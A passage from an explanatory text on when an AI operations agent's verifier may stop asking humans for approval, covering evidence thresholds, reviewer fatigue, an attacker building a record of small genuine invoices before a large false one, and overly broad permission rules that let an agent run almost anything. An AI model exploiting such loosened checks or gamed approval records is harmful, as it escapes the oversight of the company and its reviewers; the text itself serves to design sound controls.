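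Repeated approvals can be weak evidence. Salerno and colleagues warn that they may reflect fatigue or a deadline. Before relying on them, the company should check that the same reviewers catch planted violations. An attacker could also build up a record of small, genuine invoices before sending a large false one.

The number of approvals needed before the verifier can stop asking depends on the possible loss. With the careful reviewer from the lease example, allowing the action is cheaper than reviewing it only when the chance of a violation is below about 0.06%. Showing that the chance is this low would take roughly 5,400 reviews without a violation, by the same 3/*n* estimate used for false blocks, so 40 approvals are far too few. For a $400 payment with the same review costs, the threshold is about 6.8%, and 45 reviews without a violation would be enough. If reviewers wrongly approved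 some violations, both samples would make the actions look safer than they are.

Some decisions should stay with a person, no matter how often that person approves. Examples are irreversible actions that could cause very large losses, cases where the deciding fact differs each time, and exceptions granted for a single project.

A tired reviewer may create an overly broad rule to stop the approval prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had created a rule allowing certain shell commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python or JavaScript program, which in practice allows almost anything. Claude Code's auto mode ignores such rules. The operations agent's verifier should likewise refuse a new rule such as "always allow emails to Ruiz" and ask for one that names the kind of document.

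Refusals can become rules more quickly than approvals, since wrongly blocking an action usually does less harm than wrongly allowing it. If reviewers refuse three requests to email leases to surveyors because the documents contain negotiating limits, the owner can block such emails straight away and add exceptions later.

*Hedwig (2026)* describes a coding agent that learns when to check in from a developer's past decisions. It keeps fixed limits separate from this learned guidance and explains why whenever it asks. For the operations agent, learned guidance could safely add requests or change the order in which a reviewer sees them. It shouldn't remove a request that a rule requires, because one reviewer's tolerance for risk would then replace the company's policy.
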